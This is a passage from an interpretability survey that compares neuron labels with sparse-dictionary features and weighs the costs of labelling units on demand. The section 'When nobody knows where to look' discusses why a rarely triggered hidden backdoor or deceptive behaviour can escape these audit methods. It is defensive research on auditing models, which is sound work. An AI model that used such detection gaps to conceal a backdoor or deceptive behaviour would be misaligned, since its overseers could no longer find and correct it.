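Direct comparisons have mostly favoured features over neurons, including Templeton and colleagues' test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues also got lower scores for neurons, even when they kept only the strongest neurons at each token. Both studies used explainers from 2024 that saw only activating text, so neither tested the kind of description Goodfire's agents write.

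A more recent comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski supports both sides. Instead of SAEs, they used transcoders, which are related networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. They tested whether a unit's activating texts could be told apart from other units' texts. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range. Goodfire's results therefore depend on its focus on strong activations.

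Features also did much better on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. The neuron figure was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons for its size. Neurons are therefore a poor replacement for a dictionary when an investigator wants a unit for one specific name or phrase.

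But in the late layers of the four Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B, 6% to 37% of transcoder features closely matched a single neuron, and these features produced well over half of all feature activations. They were also the most likely to reappear when training started from another seed. When Shabalin and Piotrowski widened a transcoder from 32,000 features to a million, the number that reappeared rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. Most labels for the million-feature transcoder would therefore describe features that a second training run would not find.

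*DUNE* (2026), which splits polysemantic neurons into subunits, shows another difficulty. One neuron in Gemma 3 270M got an automated score of 0.93 even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method divided this neuron and two others into 67 subunits. If many neurons need such treatment, labelling neurons loses the advantage of having fewer units to label. However, the model is very small, and its neurons may be coarser than those of a larger one.

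### Replies to Goodfire

In late November, a group called inneratom-ai posted a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). The group took the 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in three other families, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.

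A Gemma 3 27B dictionary at the medium sparsity setting has between 30 and 60 active features per token, so using one dictionary for each of the 62 layers would give fewer than 4,000 active features. This comparison favours the features, because substituting their reconstructions at every layer would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%. Even so, a complete neuron-level account of one token would be enormous. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found were small because each had to preserve only one behaviour.

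The inneratom-ai group also questions Goodfire's sparsity figure, which left out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. These results don't test whether neurons have one main function, but the group has promised a labelling study of the 90% claim.

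Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, is closer to Goodfire's view. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs the compression more than the neurons do, so she expects superposition only in the residual stream. If she is right, neuron labels could describe what each MLP adds, but the concepts stored in the residual stream might still need a dictionary.

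### Labelling only what a question needs

A lab can avoid labelling most neurons or features by waiting until it has a question, then labelling only the relevant ones. When the question is about a particular output, attribution can identify them. In the Dallas example, this selected 257 neurons, each with an attribution of at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits. Having an agent label them at $1.70 each would cost about $440, compared with $1.6 million for both poles of all the model's neurons at the same rate.

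When the question is about a kind of text or behaviour, researchers can contrast two sets of prompts instead. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B grade 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They looked for SAE features that activated more often on the summaries that human experts had rated highly, or more often on the poor ones. If $p$ is the share of a feature's activations that fall on good summaries and $\pi_0$ is the share of all summaries that are good, the effect size is

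$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \arcsin\sqrt{\pi_0}\right)$$

They kept features for which $|h|$ exceeded 0.2 and the difference was statistically significant. If half the summaries are good, a feature needs about 60% of its activations to fall on either the good summaries or the rest to qualify. This selected 140 of the dictionary's 16,384 features across the four criteria. When the researchers shuffled the experts' ratings, two to five features per criterion passed, compared with 42 to 87 for the real ratings.

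The number of features selected hardly depended on dictionary size. With a dictionary 16 times larger, containing 262,000 features, the method selected 68 for coherence instead of 74, and 65 for relevance instead of 79. With labelling on demand, the amount of labelling therefore need not grow with the dictionary, at least for a question as narrow as this one, which concerned a single token position just before the model gave its grade.

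### Missing and unsuitable labels

Selecting features also exposes gaps in public label collections. When Haldar and colleagues looked up their 140 features on Neuronpedia, 27 (19%) had no label. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had written the labels for all the others. For Qwen 3.5, Neuronpedia covered only layer 31, while the study's main results came from layer 53.

The existing labels were not much help. Of the 140 features, 36 had labels about numbers or quantities and 21 about code or markup. Only a few labels concerned the quality of writing. Yet simple classifiers trained on the features agreed with the experts better than the model's own grades did in seven of eight comparisons across the two models. Haldar and colleagues point out that a label written from general web text describes what a feature does there, and the feature may play another role in grading. Some of the number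 features may simply help the model write down a grade.

Labelling on demand can correct this, because the explainer can work from the texts in which the question arose. At $1.70 each, new labels for all 140 features would cost about $240. Relying on stored labels without checking them is riskier. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used Transluce's neuron labels to study moral reasoning and acknowledges not verifying them on its own prompts. Its summary titles for groups of neurons had never been scored against activations.

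Even good labels may not show which feature affects a model's answer. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a prompt asking for the colour of a sapphire. Three features seem to be about blue, judging by their standard descriptions, but only one of them affects the answer when steered. To find it, an investigator would need to steer each candidate, which is practical for three features but not for millions.

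### When nobody knows where to look

Both kinds of selection require an example of the behaviour. Suppose a model has a hidden backdoor that one prompt in a million triggers. A sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including a trigger, and without one there is no output to trace and no second group of prompts to compare. Comparing two groups of prompts can also pick up the wrong difference. If all the deceptive prompts in a test happen to concern crime, the comparison will select crime features along with any for deception.

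Selecting which units to label can leave out relevant ones even when the examples are good. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined neurons chosen by a classifier that predicts false answers and is penalised for using many neurons. The chosen neurons predicted hallucinations well, and suppressing them changed the model's accuracy. But the classifier had picked representatives from groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three question sets. An investigator who labels only the chosen neurons may conclude that they are the mechanism when many others carry the same signal.

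If an investigator suspects that fine-tuning introduced a problem, comparing the model with its earlier version can replace the missing examples. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions learned in pretraining, and they built auditing methods that find a trained behaviour from the weights. Existing labels could then cover most neurons, and the investigator would only need to look closely at those that changed. The comparison doesn't help with a problem that was already in the base model.

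For problems of that kind, an investigator has to search broadly, using either a complete set of labels or descriptions of whole activations, such as those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A lab could combine full labelling with labelling on demand by having a cheap model label every neuron, to give investigators something to search, and running agents only on the units that a search, an attribution or a contrast picks out.
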